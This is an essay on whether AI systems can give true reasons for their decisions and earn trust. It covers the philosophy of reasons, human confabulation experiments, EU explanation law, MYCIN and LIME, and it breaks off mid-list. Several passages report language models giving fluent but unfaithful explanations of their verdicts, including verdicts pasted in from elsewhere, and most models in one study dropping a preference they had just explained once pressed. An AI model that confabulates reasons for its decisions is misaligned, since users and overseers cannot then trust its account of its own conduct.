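# Whether AI systems can give reasons for what they do and be trusted as people are

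## Giving a reason, observing oneself and being trusted

A reason for action is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something, or the consideration on which somebody in fact did it. When people answer the question "why did you do that?", they help the listener judge the act, predict what the speaker will do next and decide how far to trust her. The practice works fairly well, although psychologists have found that people observe their own minds poorly. A language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it, will also give a reason for almost any output if a user asks for one, and the reason usually sounds sensible. That leaves open whether it is a reason in the sense in which people give reasons, and whether a system deserves trust because its reasons are consistent. Both questions depend on distinctions that everyday talk blurs. They can be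 seen in a simple case, in which a recruiter reads an application, rejects it and tells the applicant that she has "too little experience".

### What the recruiter's sentence could be about

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of reason. A normative reason favours the act and helps to justify it. A motivating reason is the consideration on which the agent acted. An explanatory reason is any fact that explains why the act happened, and the agent may never have considered it, as with tiredness. In the recruiter's case, these are the justification, the motivating reason and the cause.

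Suppose the job calls for five years in a similar post and the applicant has one. His lack of experience is a reason to reject him, whoever the recruiter is and whatever her motives. If she rejected him because of it, it was also her motivating reason. But she may have rejected him because her cousin wants the job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which a corrupt finance minister introduces a sugar tax that would reduce child obesity, but does so to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. In such cases the stated reason justifies the decision but is not the real motive.

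A stated reason can just as easily report someone's motive accurately and fail to justify what they do. If the recruiter misreads the dates and takes seven years of experience for one, "too little experience" accurately reports her motive but does not justify her decision. Similarly, Othello kills Desdemona for an infidelity that never took place. He acts on the supposed infidelity, and the fact that he believes in it explains the killing. Philosophers disagree over whether a false consideration is a reason at all. The dispute is partly about words, and "motivating reason" here includes false considerations.

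Or she reads the dates correctly and cares about them, but this is her fortieth file of the day, and at nine in the morning she would have invited him to an interview. She gives her motive correctly but leaves out a good part of the cause.

When the recruiter gives her reason, she is talking about the applicant, not about a state of her brain. Most philosophers now reject the older view that motivating reasons are mental states, partly because people who deliberate think about the world and seldom about their own beliefs. Giving a reason therefore seems to require no inner observation, but it is harder when she has two reasons available and acts on only one. Suppose she knows both that the applicant is inexperienced and that her cousin has applied. The philosopher Donald Davidson used cases like this in 1963 to argue that the reasons people act on are causes of what they do. If he was right,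 "I rejected him because he had too little experience" is a causal claim about the speaker, which she may be badly placed to check.

### When the stated reason is not the real one

A recruiter who cites a candidate's inexperience to hide her cousin's interest in the job is lying. If she gives the same reason in good faith but is wrong about what influenced her, she is confabulating. Confabulation is a sincere or fluent explanation that does not report what produced the behaviour. The definition includes "fluent" to cover language models, whose explanations are plainly fluent, though it is unclear what sincerity would mean for them.

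A self-explanation is a system's statement of why it gave an answer or took an action. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it matches how the system behaves. The usual test is a counterfactual, a version of the same case with something changed. For example, if a recruiter rejects an application for "too little experience", a tester can send her the same application with seven years of experience on it. If she rejects that too, her explanation was either unfaithful or, if she had two sufficient grounds, incomplete.

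Researchers often use the word "faithfulness" differently. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) define it as the extent to which an explanation reflects the model's underlying decision process. That definition includes the model's inner workings, which are worth keeping separate from its behaviour because an explanation can fit what a system does without reflecting how it does it. Their distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation appears to people, is useful as it stands. They cite findings that people often find a language model's explanations persuasive even when its answer is wrong.

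They are also sceptical of tests that change the input, with some justification. A language model's answer can change when a comma is removed, or even when the same text is run twice. It can also stay the same when it should change. For example, models may still assign a sentiment to a passage after every word expressing one has been removed. One changed answer therefore proves little, and a careful tester needs to do many runs and compare the effect of the edit that should matter with the effects of edits that should not.

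A self-report is grounded if the process it describes caused it. Suppose the recruiter has an assistant who has watched a hundred of her decisions and noticed that she rejects everyone with less than five years' experience. He tells the applicant "too little experience", and he is right, but he inferred this from her record. The recruiter may explain her own decisions in the same way. She sees a thin application, sees that she has rejected it, and gives the reason anybody would give. Her reason may well fit her behaviour, but she would have given it even if something else had moved her. Introspection, strictly understood, requires a self-report that is both faithful and grounded. A speaker has privileged access if she can report facts about herself better than an outside observer with the same evidence could. The assistant's success is a reason to wonder whether the recruiter has such access.

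Faithfulness and grounding concern a decision already made, but a stated reason can also guide later decisions. Suppose the recruiter tells one applicant that she is rejecting him for "too little experience", and a week later she meets a charming applicant with two years' experience. If she holds to the requirement because she stated it, "too little experience" has become a regulative reason, a stated reason that the speaker later acts on because she stated it. This can happen even if the reason was a confabulation when she first gave it.

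These definitions give three questions to put to any system that explains itself:

- Does the stated reason match the behaviour?
- Does the report come from what caused the behaviour?
- Does the reason govern what the system does next?

Whether a stated reason matches behaviour, whether it comes from the cause of that behaviour, and whether it predicts later behaviour are separate questions, and their answers can differ. The assistant's statement matches the recruiter's behaviour but does not come from its cause. If a recruiter makes up a reason for what they did last week and then sticks to it, they are wrong about why they acted, but their later behaviour is quite predictable.

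### Trust and reliance

The applicant may want only predictability, but trust involves more than that. Relying on someone means counting on her to perform, while trusting her also involves an expectation about her motives or commitments. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier argued that we trust people when we rely on their good will, and that those who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Kant's neighbours used his regular walks as a clock. They might have been disappointed if he had slept in one day, but he would not have let them down, because he never took his walk for their sake. Similarly, an applicant who counts on a recruiter's fear of a lawsuit to keep her honest is only relying on her. If he believes she wants to give him a fair hearing, he trusts her, and has a grievance if she never opened his file. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* criticises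 most later writers for dropping "let down" from Baier's account. The term suits this case better than "betrayed", since a careless reason in a rejection letter is seldom a betrayal.

The political theorist Russell Hardin, by contrast, held that a trustworthy person makes the other party's interests part of her own because she wants the relationship to continue (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Trust*). Faulkner (2017), in *The Problem of Trust*, reports that on Hardin's view, Kant's neighbours could have trusted him to take his walk only if he had their interests at heart in deciding to take it. Faulkner objects that this gives no ground for trust in a single encounter, where there is no relationship to continue. The objection applies to most applicants, who deal with a recruiter only once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the case of an employer who treats the women on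 his staff well only so that they will stay and he can go on fantasising about them. He takes their interests into account enough to pass Hardin's test, but they would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive.

To avoid such puzzles about motive, the philosopher Katherine Hawley held that a trustworthy person need only have a commitment and act in line with it, whatever their motive. Such commitments can be implicit or even unwelcome, in which case an observer may learn little from them about what the person will do. Still, hers is the account that gives stated reasons the clearest role. For example, a recruiter who tells one applicant "we require five years" has come close to committing herself to requiring the same of the next. Whether any of this applies to machines is contested. Hardin said that he would not trust "a fully programmed automaton". Hatherley (2023) quotes this remark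 in *Data over dialogue*, arguing that people can rely on AI systems but cannot coherently trust them.

### How a language model answers "why did you do that?"

A language model could do the recruiter's job. The employer's software supplies the job advertisement, the application and an instruction to decide, and the model outputs "Reject". The applicant then types, "Why did you do that?" The same model generates the answer, rather than a separate part of the program that explains decisions.

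1. The software adds the question to the end of the existing text. The input now consists of the advertisement, the application, the instruction, the word "Reject" and the question. The software cuts all of it into tokens, which are words or parts of words.
2. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer a mechanism called attention mixes into each token's list some information from the lists of earlier tokens, and further arithmetic then transforms every list separately. The numbers that the network computes in this way are its activations. The weights, a much larger set of numbers that training has fixed beforehand, determine what the arithmetic does.
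3. From the activations at the last token the network computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, perhaps "Too", adds it to the text and repeats the procedure until the answer is complete.

The model produced "Reject" in the same way, so the explanation is more predicted text. Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that a true explanation of the output would refer to the training data, weights or activations that produced it. If the model cannot draw on that information while it generates the explanation, he argues, the explanation cannot reflect it. Herrewijnen and colleagues state unconditionally that language models lack access to the internal processes that generate their outputs. The popular version of the claim is that a chatbot keeps only its words and loses everything else as soon as it has produced them.

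The model does have a link to its earlier computation, through its activations. Let h(t, l) be the activations at token t after layer l. In the usual kind of language model, h(t, l) depends only on the weights and on h(1, l−1), …, h(t, l−1), the previous layer's activations at that token and the tokens before it. Adding a question at the end therefore doesn't change the activations over the application and the instruction, including those from which the network computed "Reject". The software normally stores the results it will need again. If it has discarded them, it can recompute them from the same text, apart from small rounding differences. When the network then generates its explanation, attention draws on those same positions.

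A model's explanation of a decision is only partly linked to the computation that produced the decision. A layer can draw only on the output of the layer below it at earlier tokens, so a result that emerged near the top layer becomes available only near the top, with few layers left to turn it into words. The model also doesn't receive its final probabilities as input. If "Reject" had a probability of 51 per cent and the alternative 49, the text used in the next step includes "Reject" but not the margin, though activations in lower layers may carry some sign of it. Some services also delete a model's chain of thought, the intermediate text it writes before its final answer, when the next message arrives, so the recomputed activations are no longer the ones behind the decision.

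Sarkar's argument is stronger when applied to the weights and the training history. The weights shape every step of the computation, but the network cannot look them up, much as the recruiter cannot inspect her synapses. It also contains no record of which training examples made it favour long careers. A model may produce true statements about its training because the training text or the prompt described that training, but anyone with the same documents could do the same.

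Another part of his argument still holds after the correction. The activations are available, but nothing in the three steps ensures that the explanation depends on the ones that settled the verdict. The text also contains the application and the word "Reject", and an outsider could come up with "too little experience" from those alone. Training mostly rewards explanations that people find good, whether or not they match the activations. If a user pastes in a verdict from somewhere else, the model will usually explain it just as smoothly.

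On the other hand, Sarkar's standard for a true explanation is very high. He notes that people rarely mention psychological or neural mechanisms when they explain their behaviour. The recruiter's explanation, "too little experience", doesn't mention neurons either, and nobody faults her for that. It seems fairer to judge the model as we would judge her, by asking whether the stated consideration made the difference and whether the model reported it because it did.

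### An outside check

Interpretability researchers study what a network computes by examining and altering its weights and activations. In the hiring case, a researcher could record the activations while the network processes the application and look for one pattern that tracks years of experience and another that tracks the applicant's age. She could then suppress each pattern in turn and rerun the model. If the verdict changes only when she suppresses the experience pattern, she has evidence that it depended on experience rather than age. To test the self-report, she could alter the pattern behind the verdict, leave the text unchanged, and see whether the stated reason changes too. If the stated reason is "too little experience" whichever pattern drove the verdict, the explanation is not grounded.

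Researchers can run experiments on language models that psychologists have rarely been able to run on people. A psychologist can give a recruiter altered applications and compare her stated reasons with what affected her decisions across many of them. He cannot temporarily switch off her sensitivity to age while leaving the rest of her mind alone, or have her make the same decision a thousand times from an identical starting state. With a language model, a researcher can easily repeat a decision from the same starting state and can try to switch off a single sensitivity.

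This attempt may fail because age and experience rise together, so a pattern that seems to track one may also carry information about the other. Suppressing the pattern may also disturb computations that have nothing to do with hiring. A person still has to decide what each pattern represents, and Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that the work is so complex that only people with advanced expertise can do it. It also requires access to the network itself. Companies that sell their strongest models as a service generally keep the weights private, so only the developer's staff, or outsiders to whom the developer gives access, can check those models this way.

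## People who defend a choice they did not make

Psychologists cannot remove one influence on a person's decision and rerun it, so they arrange a choice about which they know something the chooser does not, then ask her why she chose as she did. Such experiments are the main evidence that people confabulate. They have also become the main evidence for the claim that nobody should expect better explanations from a computer than from a person.

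### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by, in what looked like a consumer survey, which pair was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and virtually everyone denied it when the interviewers asked directly whether position might have mattered.

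Nisbett and Wilson discovered the effect of position by accident, when they tried and failed to influence people through the smell of the garments. They could only guess why position mattered. Perhaps shoppers are used to looking around before they commit, and so hold off on whatever they see first.

To explain the answers, they argued more ambitiously that people who answer a why-question mostly do not look inward at all. They ask themselves what would plausibly lead someone to make that choice, and good fabric seems a plausible reason, while a place on a table does not. On this view, a report can be correct when the real cause happens to be obvious, but it comes from the same guesswork as the wrong ones. Such correct reports are faithful without being grounded, like the statements of the recruiter's assistant who knows her only from her record.

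Another of their studies supports this best. They gave 152 students a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without two descriptive passages, and asked how strongly it affected them. Neither passage made a detectable difference, yet 86 per cent of the students who had read a description of a baby's messy crib said that it had increased the impact. When students whose version had lacked the passages were then shown them, they predicted almost exactly the effects that the others had wrongly reported. Readers who were consulting their own reactions should have done better than people who had no such reaction to consult. They did no better, so in this study at least they had no privileged access to what had affected them.

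Nisbett and Wilson did not claim that people can never report their reasons. They admitted choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than their subjects' reports. They allowed that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also conceded that the influence they had planted may have been only one cause among several. In one study, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", which made them more likely to answer "Tide" when an experimenter later asked them to name a detergent. The students explained this answer with remarks like "My mother uses Tide". Across eight such cues, the frequency of the target answers rose from 10 to 20 per cent, but a mother's use of Tide may well have influenced a student's answer too.

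The position effect may also be less general than its fame suggests. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists several other experiments in which people choosing among similar items, from highlighter pens to chewing gum, tended to favour the middle. Those experiments don't refute the result from the shop, but 52 shoppers is a small sample for a theory of self-knowledge.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) accepts the result but disputes the usual interpretation. It argues that introspection could acquaint someone with her own deciding but not with its psychological causes, so a shopper's ignorance about position is no evidence against introspection. This argument has some merit. If a shopper says she took the last pair because it felt softer, and it did feel softer to her, that was her motivating reason, even though the softness was imaginary and she felt it only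 because she came to that pair last. Like the recruiter with her fortieth file of the day, she is right about her motive but ignorant of a good part of its cause. The stockings study does not distinguish this shopper from one who invented the softness when the interviewer asked.

### Swapped faces

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues used a card trick to catch people giving reasons that could not have been their motives. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three rounds, the experimenter had hidden a copy of the other face behind each photograph. After participants chose, he slid them the hidden card, so that they picked up the face they had turned down, and asked why they had chosen it.

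After excluding two people who had seen how the trick worked, the experimenters had 354 swaps to analyse. Participants noticed 46 of them at the time, or 13 per cent. The experimenters then interviewed everyone with increasingly pointed questions, and finally explained the trick and let anyone who claimed to have noticed something sort through the pictures. Counting detections of every sort, participants caught no more than 26 per cent of the swaps. They caught swaps between dissimilar faces no more often than swaps between similar ones. Unlimited time to decide helped a little. Among the people who noticed nothing, 84 per cent believed they would have spotted such a swap if anyone had tried it on them.

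The interviewers had asked them about this as if the experiment were imaginary. Many were surprised, and some disbelieving, to learn that they had just taken part in it.

Some participants may have noticed the swap but kept quiet out of politeness, since it is awkward to tell an experimenter that he has handed over the wrong card. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that the interviews were evidence against this. He and his colleagues acknowledge that most participants would have caught the swaps at once if they had been asked to look for them.

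Some of the reasons can only have been about the swapped-in face. One participant who had picked a blonde woman said he had made his choice because of the woman's dark hair. Other reasons must have come from the original choice. One participant, holding a picture of a solemn woman, said he had chosen her because she smiled. Many remarks, such as those about a nose or a personality, could fit either face. Johansson and colleagues compared the reasons people gave after swaps with those given after ordinary choices, and found no difference in length, confidence, emotion or detail.

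Their comparison doesn't support the radical reading they mention, on which ordinary reasons are also suspect and confabulation is the norm. Two explanations can sound alike and have different origins, and nobody could check the origins of the explanations for ordinary choices. The result is still a problem for anyone who has to decide whether to believe a reason, because in this experiment a confident and detailed answer was no sign of a true one.

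People often miss a swap when they have chosen between strangers' faces or between jams. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) reports that people who tasted jams and smelled teas noticed no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when cinnamon-apple jam was swapped for bitter grapefruit. People notice more swaps when they have a settled view to defend. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that in earlier work on moral attitudes, people caught between a third and a half of the altered answers at the time.

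Wu's preprint tests the swap on annotators, the people who judge which of two answers is better and whose judgements developers use, in part, to train language models. Wu recruited 50 annotators online and gave each one 20 pairs of answers. In four of the 20 rounds, the next page showed the answer the annotator had rejected, labelled it as the selected one, and asked for a justification. Annotators objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and did not detect the other 91 per cent. Of the 50 annotators, 39 objected to none of their four swaps.

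The justifications suggest that people talked themselves into the wrong answer in fewer than 91 per cent of cases. In 42 of the 200 swaps (21 per cent), annotators clearly confabulated, praising something that appeared only in the substituted text. In 69, they described the answer they had originally picked, apparently without noticing that it was no longer on the screen. Another 71 justifications were remarks like "Good response. I like it". Language models did most of this sorting, with manual checks, so the exact proportions are somewhat uncertain. Annotators who described their original choice may still have been wrong about which feature of it they preferred, but they had not simply invented a reason for whatever was in front of them.

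### Asking during the task

In all of these experiments the question came after the choice. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that this timing matters. A person who thinks aloud while she works on a problem reports what is in her short-term memory. If someone asks her later why she took a certain step, she may have to infer things that she never attended to. Nisbett and Wilson were open to this objection because they questioned people seconds or minutes after the response, never during a decision.

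Ericsson and Simon based their case on a model of how people produce verbal reports. Direct comparisons of reports made during a decision with reports made afterwards were slow to follow. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000), which presents itself as the first, found that reports made during a decision were generally more numerous and gave more insight into the intermediate steps.

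If the stockings shoppers had been thinking aloud, they probably still would not have mentioned the order of the pairs, because it may never have entered their thoughts. But participants in the swap experiments might well have said something about the face they preferred while they were still looking at both. Researchers could then have checked the participants' later reasons against those remarks.

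The evidence supports the claim that when people explain a quick choice after the fact, they often give a reason that did not influence the choice, and neither they nor their listeners can tell. It does not support the much broader claim that human reasons are worthless in general.

### The equal-opacity argument

Critics of automated decisions often complain that nobody can say why the system decided as it did. John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) and the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2021) reply that human deciders are no better off, and Buckner cites the swapped faces as evidence. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, calls this the equal opacity argument. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

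1. People often do not know what caused their decisions, and they make up sensible-sounding reasons afterwards.
2. We accept these reasons as good enough and go on trusting people to decide.
3. Machines can supply reasons that are no worse as a guide to their decisions.
4. It is a double standard to demand more of a machine than of a person in the same position.
5. Therefore we should accept such reasons from machines.

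In a later paper, Zerilli says an explanation is "good enough" if it lets people predict a system's outputs from its inputs well above chance, and at least as accurately as human reasons let us predict human decisions. He sees no reason to think a machine's reasons would do worse. But the claim that they do no worse is a guess until someone tests it, and Peters knew of no study that had directly compared the two kinds of explanation.

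Peters also objects that Zerilli and colleagues infer too much from the finding that people are frequently mistaken about their motives. They conclude that human decisions are no more transparent than those of AI systems. This doesn't follow, because people may often be wrong about their motives and still be wrong less often than AI systems are about theirs.

Whether we accept people's reasons as good enough depends on who is deciding what. A shopper can give any reason she likes for choosing a pair of stockings, but a judge has to give reasons that a higher court can examine. The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, arguing against the equal-opacity view, says that such institutions exist partly to make up for the limits of individual minds. Someone impressed by the choice-blindness experiments could also conclude that we should stop taking people's word for why they chose something. Treating people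 and machines consistently doesn't settle whether to relax the standard for machines or tighten it for everyone.

### Stating a reason as a commitment

Peters's main reply, which does not dispute the evidence of confabulation, is that the equal-opacity argument wrongly treats a stated reason purely as a report on the past. He draws on philosophical work about "mindshaping", the practice of bringing minds, including one's own, into line with what people say about them. Someone who says "I believe the shop is shut" describes herself and also takes on a role. She ought to say the same if asked again, and she ought not to set off to shop there.

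Peters argues that reasons work in the same way, and his example is also a recruiter. She rejects an applicant and says that his CV shows too little relevant experience. Shortly afterwards, with no new evidence, she makes a decision that conflicts with this reason. People who find out will accuse her of inconsistency, rather than calmly conclude that experience is sometimes a reason for her and sometimes isn't. Peters takes the accusation as evidence that her statement was a commitment, since it would be odd to criticise someone for merely guessing wrong about her own psychology.

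Others therefore hold her to the reason she gave, and she adjusts because she has learned since childhood to fit her actions to her words. Her commitment cannot change why she rejected the first applicant, but it can help decide the next case, either alongside whatever moved her the first time or against it. If it does, "too little experience" has become a regulative reason, and it gradually becomes an accurate account of how she decides.

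Peters contrasts her with an automated system made of two programs. One is a "black box", a network so complex that nobody can follow how it reaches its decisions. The other explains those decisions from outside and sends nothing back to the black box. A well-known explainer called LIME makes small changes to the input, observes how the black box's output changes, and fits a much simpler formula that imitates the black box for inputs close to the original. It then lists the features that count most in the formula, such as "sneeze, headache, no fatigue, so flu".

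Suppose a court uses such a system to predict whether prisoners will reoffend, and criminal history, age and ethnicity are correlated in the records. The explainer might give a prisoner's age as the reason when the black box relies on ethnicity. Because of the correlation, people who trust the explanation will often predict the system's output correctly, but they will get the other cases wrong until a programmer finds the mistake. By contrast, Peters argues that a human official who wrongly cited age would tend to start giving age some weight.

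Peters thinks engineers would usually have a reason not to add the missing feedback. He accepts, for the sake of argument, his opponents' claim that the most accurate systems are also the most opaque. If such a system had to follow a simple explainer's formula, it would lose the accuracy people bought it for, and they might as well use the formula alone.

Peters also argues that people can have reasons for decisions they cannot explain. An experienced doctor may be sure of a diagnosis but unable to say why, because rules that she once learned and applied deliberately have become habit. A network that has extracted correlations from data has no such history of reasoning. Peters admits that people absorb prejudices in the same way, which limits how much his argument can reassure a patient.

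He concludes only that human reasons are sometimes more transparent than a machine's, most likely in fields such as medicine and law where colleagues check one another, and that weakness of will can always get in the way. He therefore warns that people who hear a machine give a reason in the human style will assume the machine will abide by it, because human speakers generally do. Designers who make automated explanations sound more human would then win trust on a false basis.

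### The follow-up experiments

Peters's view depends on whether participants in the choice-blindness studies stood by the choice they went on to defend, and two follow-up studies indicate that they did. The participants didn't stick to the choice they had made a moment earlier, which may seem to count against him, but he answers that they had not yet stated any reason for that choice.

Johansson, Hall and Sverker Sikström reported one of them in 2008. Participants saw the same pairs of faces again, and those whose choice had been swapped kept picking the face they had given reasons for rather than the one they had originally preferred.

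The other follow-up concerned politics. In the first of two experiments in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues had 140 people rate political statements. The experimenters then showed participants some of their own answers, half of which had been secretly altered. One group only had to acknowledge each answer, while the other also had to argue for it. Everyone rated the statements again, and then once more a week later. Attitudes shifted towards the false answers, and Peters stresses that the shift lasted the week especially among people who had given reasons. In his doctoral thesis, *The malleability of political attitudes*, Strandberg likewise singles out confabulatory reasoning as an important factor in the change.

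### More transparent, or only more predictable?

Suppose a participant supports a policy, argues against it because a doctored survey form has led her to believe she opposes it, and a week later does oppose it. Her statement that she opposes the policy now predicts her answers, but it is still false about what she thought before she filled in the survey. It is also harder to expose as false, because her later conduct agrees with it.

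Peters can reply that he means transparency about future decisions, and he says that nobody can alter the cause of a past one. It is also fair to answer Zerilli by the standard of predictive accuracy, since Zerilli proposed it. By that standard, the follow-ups support Peters.

These studies only partly support his thesis, however, because they measured whether people repeated a choice or an attitude, and his thesis is about reasons. Suppose a participant says that she chose a face for its earrings, and picks the same face when she sees it again. She may now be choosing by earrings, or she may just recognise the face she believes she liked. To find out, an experimenter would have to show her new faces and see whether earrings now influence her choices. A recruiter's next applicant is likewise a new case. He needs to know whether the recruiter will apply the requirement of experience to him,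 and it helps him little to know that the recruiter would reject the previous applicant again.

Peters uses a different argument for reasons than for choices: if people were routinely wrong about why they act, they would keep breaking the commitments they make when they explain themselves, and we would hear far more accusations of inconsistency than we do. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an accuser must have seen enough decisions to notice the pattern, and each rejected applicant sees only one. The stockings shoppers could have kept choosing the right-hand pair and praising its quality indefinitely without anyone complaining. Reasons like "too little experience" are also vague enough to fit most decisions a recruiter is likely to make.

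It is also unclear whether commitment explains the follow-up results. A participant who gives the same false rating a week later believes she is reporting her opinion, and nobody has threatened to criticise her if it changes. The difference between participants who argued for the rating and those who only acknowledged it is better evidence for Peters, since it suggests that giving reasons does more than plant a false memory. But arguing for a view is a good way to persuade oneself of it, with or without an audience. Strandberg and colleagues conclude that political attitudes can be stable in everyday life and still flexible once people start to argue. If so, another experimenter may be able to change the participant's attitude back by getting her to argue the opposite, and a commitment should be more stable than that.

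The reoffending example raises a further difficulty. An official who was influenced by ethnicity might sincerely cite age and pay attention to age from then on. Peters says that her commitment to using age can merge with the original cause, so ethnicity may still influence her decisions. Her record will then fit her stated reason better than before, and an inspector will find the remaining influence harder to detect. If her commitment is strong enough to end the influence of ethnicity, she becomes more transparent and, more importantly, fairer.

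A substantial part of Peters's argument still holds, but it concerns accountability more than self-knowledge. When someone states a reason, others can hold her to it. The second applicant can quote the recruiter's reason back to her and demand that she apply it to him. Katherine Hawley holds that being trustworthy means living up to one's commitments. On that account, a recruiter who applies her stated reason is trustworthy in this respect, even if she was wrong about how she first came by it. But the first applicant asked why she had turned him down, and he still doesn't know.

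### When the same system decides and explains

Peters's comparison covers a black box with a separate explainer, and he stipulates that the explainer has no effect on the decisions. A language model that explains its own verdict doesn't fit that description, because one network produces both the verdict and the explanation. If a second application arrives in the same conversation, the model's explanation of the first verdict, "too little experience", is among the inputs to the new decision, which gives the explanation the causal route that Peters finds missing.

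His point about accuracy doesn't apply either, because there is no simpler second program whose formula would limit the first one. Experiments are needed to find out whether a stated reason changes the model's later decisions, and whether it changes them in the right direction.

Even if a model's explanation influences what it does later, that influence is more fragile than a person's commitment. A recruiter still remembers her reason when she returns to work on Monday. A model that handles each application in a fresh conversation starts without its earlier explanation, unless the software stores it and inserts it again. Giving an explanation doesn't change the model's weights. Developers can train a model so that its explanations and behaviour go together, but then the developers, rather than the model, have regulated its behaviour.

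The social side of Peters's account is also harder to apply to AI systems. A user can point out an inconsistency, and the model will usually respond, but holding to a reason sometimes means resisting pressure. When Wu tried a version of the experiment on language models, most abandoned a preference they had just explained as soon as the experimenter pressed them to reconsider.

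## A phone contract refused on a credit score

Companies also use programs that cannot answer questions to make decisions about people. European law requires the companies to explain some of these decisions, and a dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract led the EU's highest court to rule on what counts as an explanation.

### What the company told CK

A mobile operator in Austria refused to make or extend a contract with a customer called CK in the court papers. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rated her not creditworthy enough.

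CK went to the Austrian data protection authority. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. The authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her this information. The company had told her only a score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It went to court, claiming that trade secrecy protected everything else. In October 2019 a federal court ruled that the company had not told her enough, but it gave her no further information. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had met its obligation, so CK sued again.

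The Vienna court that heard her case noticed that the score the company had reported to CK showed very good credit standing, while its actual profiling had left her unable to get a €10 contract. "Equal weighting" may have described some calculation, but apparently not the one that led to the refusal. A court-appointed expert said that CK needed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To check all this, she would also need a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

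The Court of Justice, however, held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the system used so that she can contest the decision, and the system's complexity does not excuse the company from providing it. The Court suggested that, for profiling like hers, it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

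An explanation that follows this suggestion has to be faithful to the system's behaviour. To satisfy the words "actually applied", it must also describe the process that produced this result. The Court also said that if the Vienna court confirms that the score Dun & Bradstreet gave CK differed from the actual one, the company must explain why.

Somebody checking whether the company's explanation is true would need the formula, which the Court thought too obscure for a customer. The Court dealt with this by separating explanation from checking. The customer gets a readable explanation, and a company that claims trade secrecy must show the protected material to the authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the customer may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake is therefore incompatible with EU law. But CK may have to rely on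 a judge's assurance that her explanation is true.

### A second right, with an uncertain starting date

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, adds a right to demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from whoever uses the system. These must cover the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision rests on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes recruitment systems, and Leaseurope, the leasing industry's trade body, notes that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness are also high-risk. The decision need not be fully automated. In a case like CK's, Article 86 would bind the phone operator, whereas she brought her GDPR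 claim against the scoring company.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Act generally applies. The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 does not postpone Article 86 by name, but it delays the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027. The amendments leave open whether the right under Article 86 already exists. One could argue that it does, because the article refers directly to the list in Annex III, or that it has nothing to apply to until the classification takes effect.

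The Act also leaves out most older systems. If a company puts a high-risk system into service before the new date, the Act will generally apply to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. A phone operator that keeps using an old scoring model may therefore never owe its customers an explanation under Article 86. The GDPR right does not depend on these dates.

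### Rules that a program could print

Some early programs could easily have described the procedure they "actually applied". MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious bacterial infections. It was an expert system, a program that applies rules people have written with the help of specialists. One of its several hundred rules was, roughly, that if an organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic, there is suggestive evidence that it belongs to the genus Bacteroides.

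A doctor could ask how MYCIN had reached a conclusion, and the program would print the rules whose conditions the case satisfied and whose conclusions it had used. It recorded these rules as it applied them and answered the doctor's question from that record, so the reason it gave was the actual cause. MYCIN's report was both faithful and grounded, so it strictly counts as introspection. Meeting that definition is not very impressive, since a till receipt is also faithful and grounded.

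William Clancey, who built a teaching program on top of MYCIN, pointed out in 1983 how much the list of rules left out. One rule excluded tetracycline for children under eight. A student who asked about it would see the rule, but not the reason, which is that the drug discolours growing teeth. Another rule checked that the patient was over 17 before checking for alcoholism. The age condition had no medical significance and was there to stop the program from asking whether a small child drank. A student who read that rule would know exactly what the program had done but could still draw the wrong medical conclusion.

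### How LIME explains a score

Programmers give a learned scoring model the records of past customers and whether they paid. An automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its scores fit those records, so the model has no written rules to print. It outputs only a score, so a company that wants an explanation may attach a second program such as LIME, the explainer in Peters's account.

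Suppose a customer has two unpaid bills and has lived at her address for three years. The model gives her 50 points out of 100, and the operator refuses anyone with fewer than 56.

1. LIME makes copies of her file and alters the number of unpaid bills or years.
2. It runs every copy through the model and records the score.
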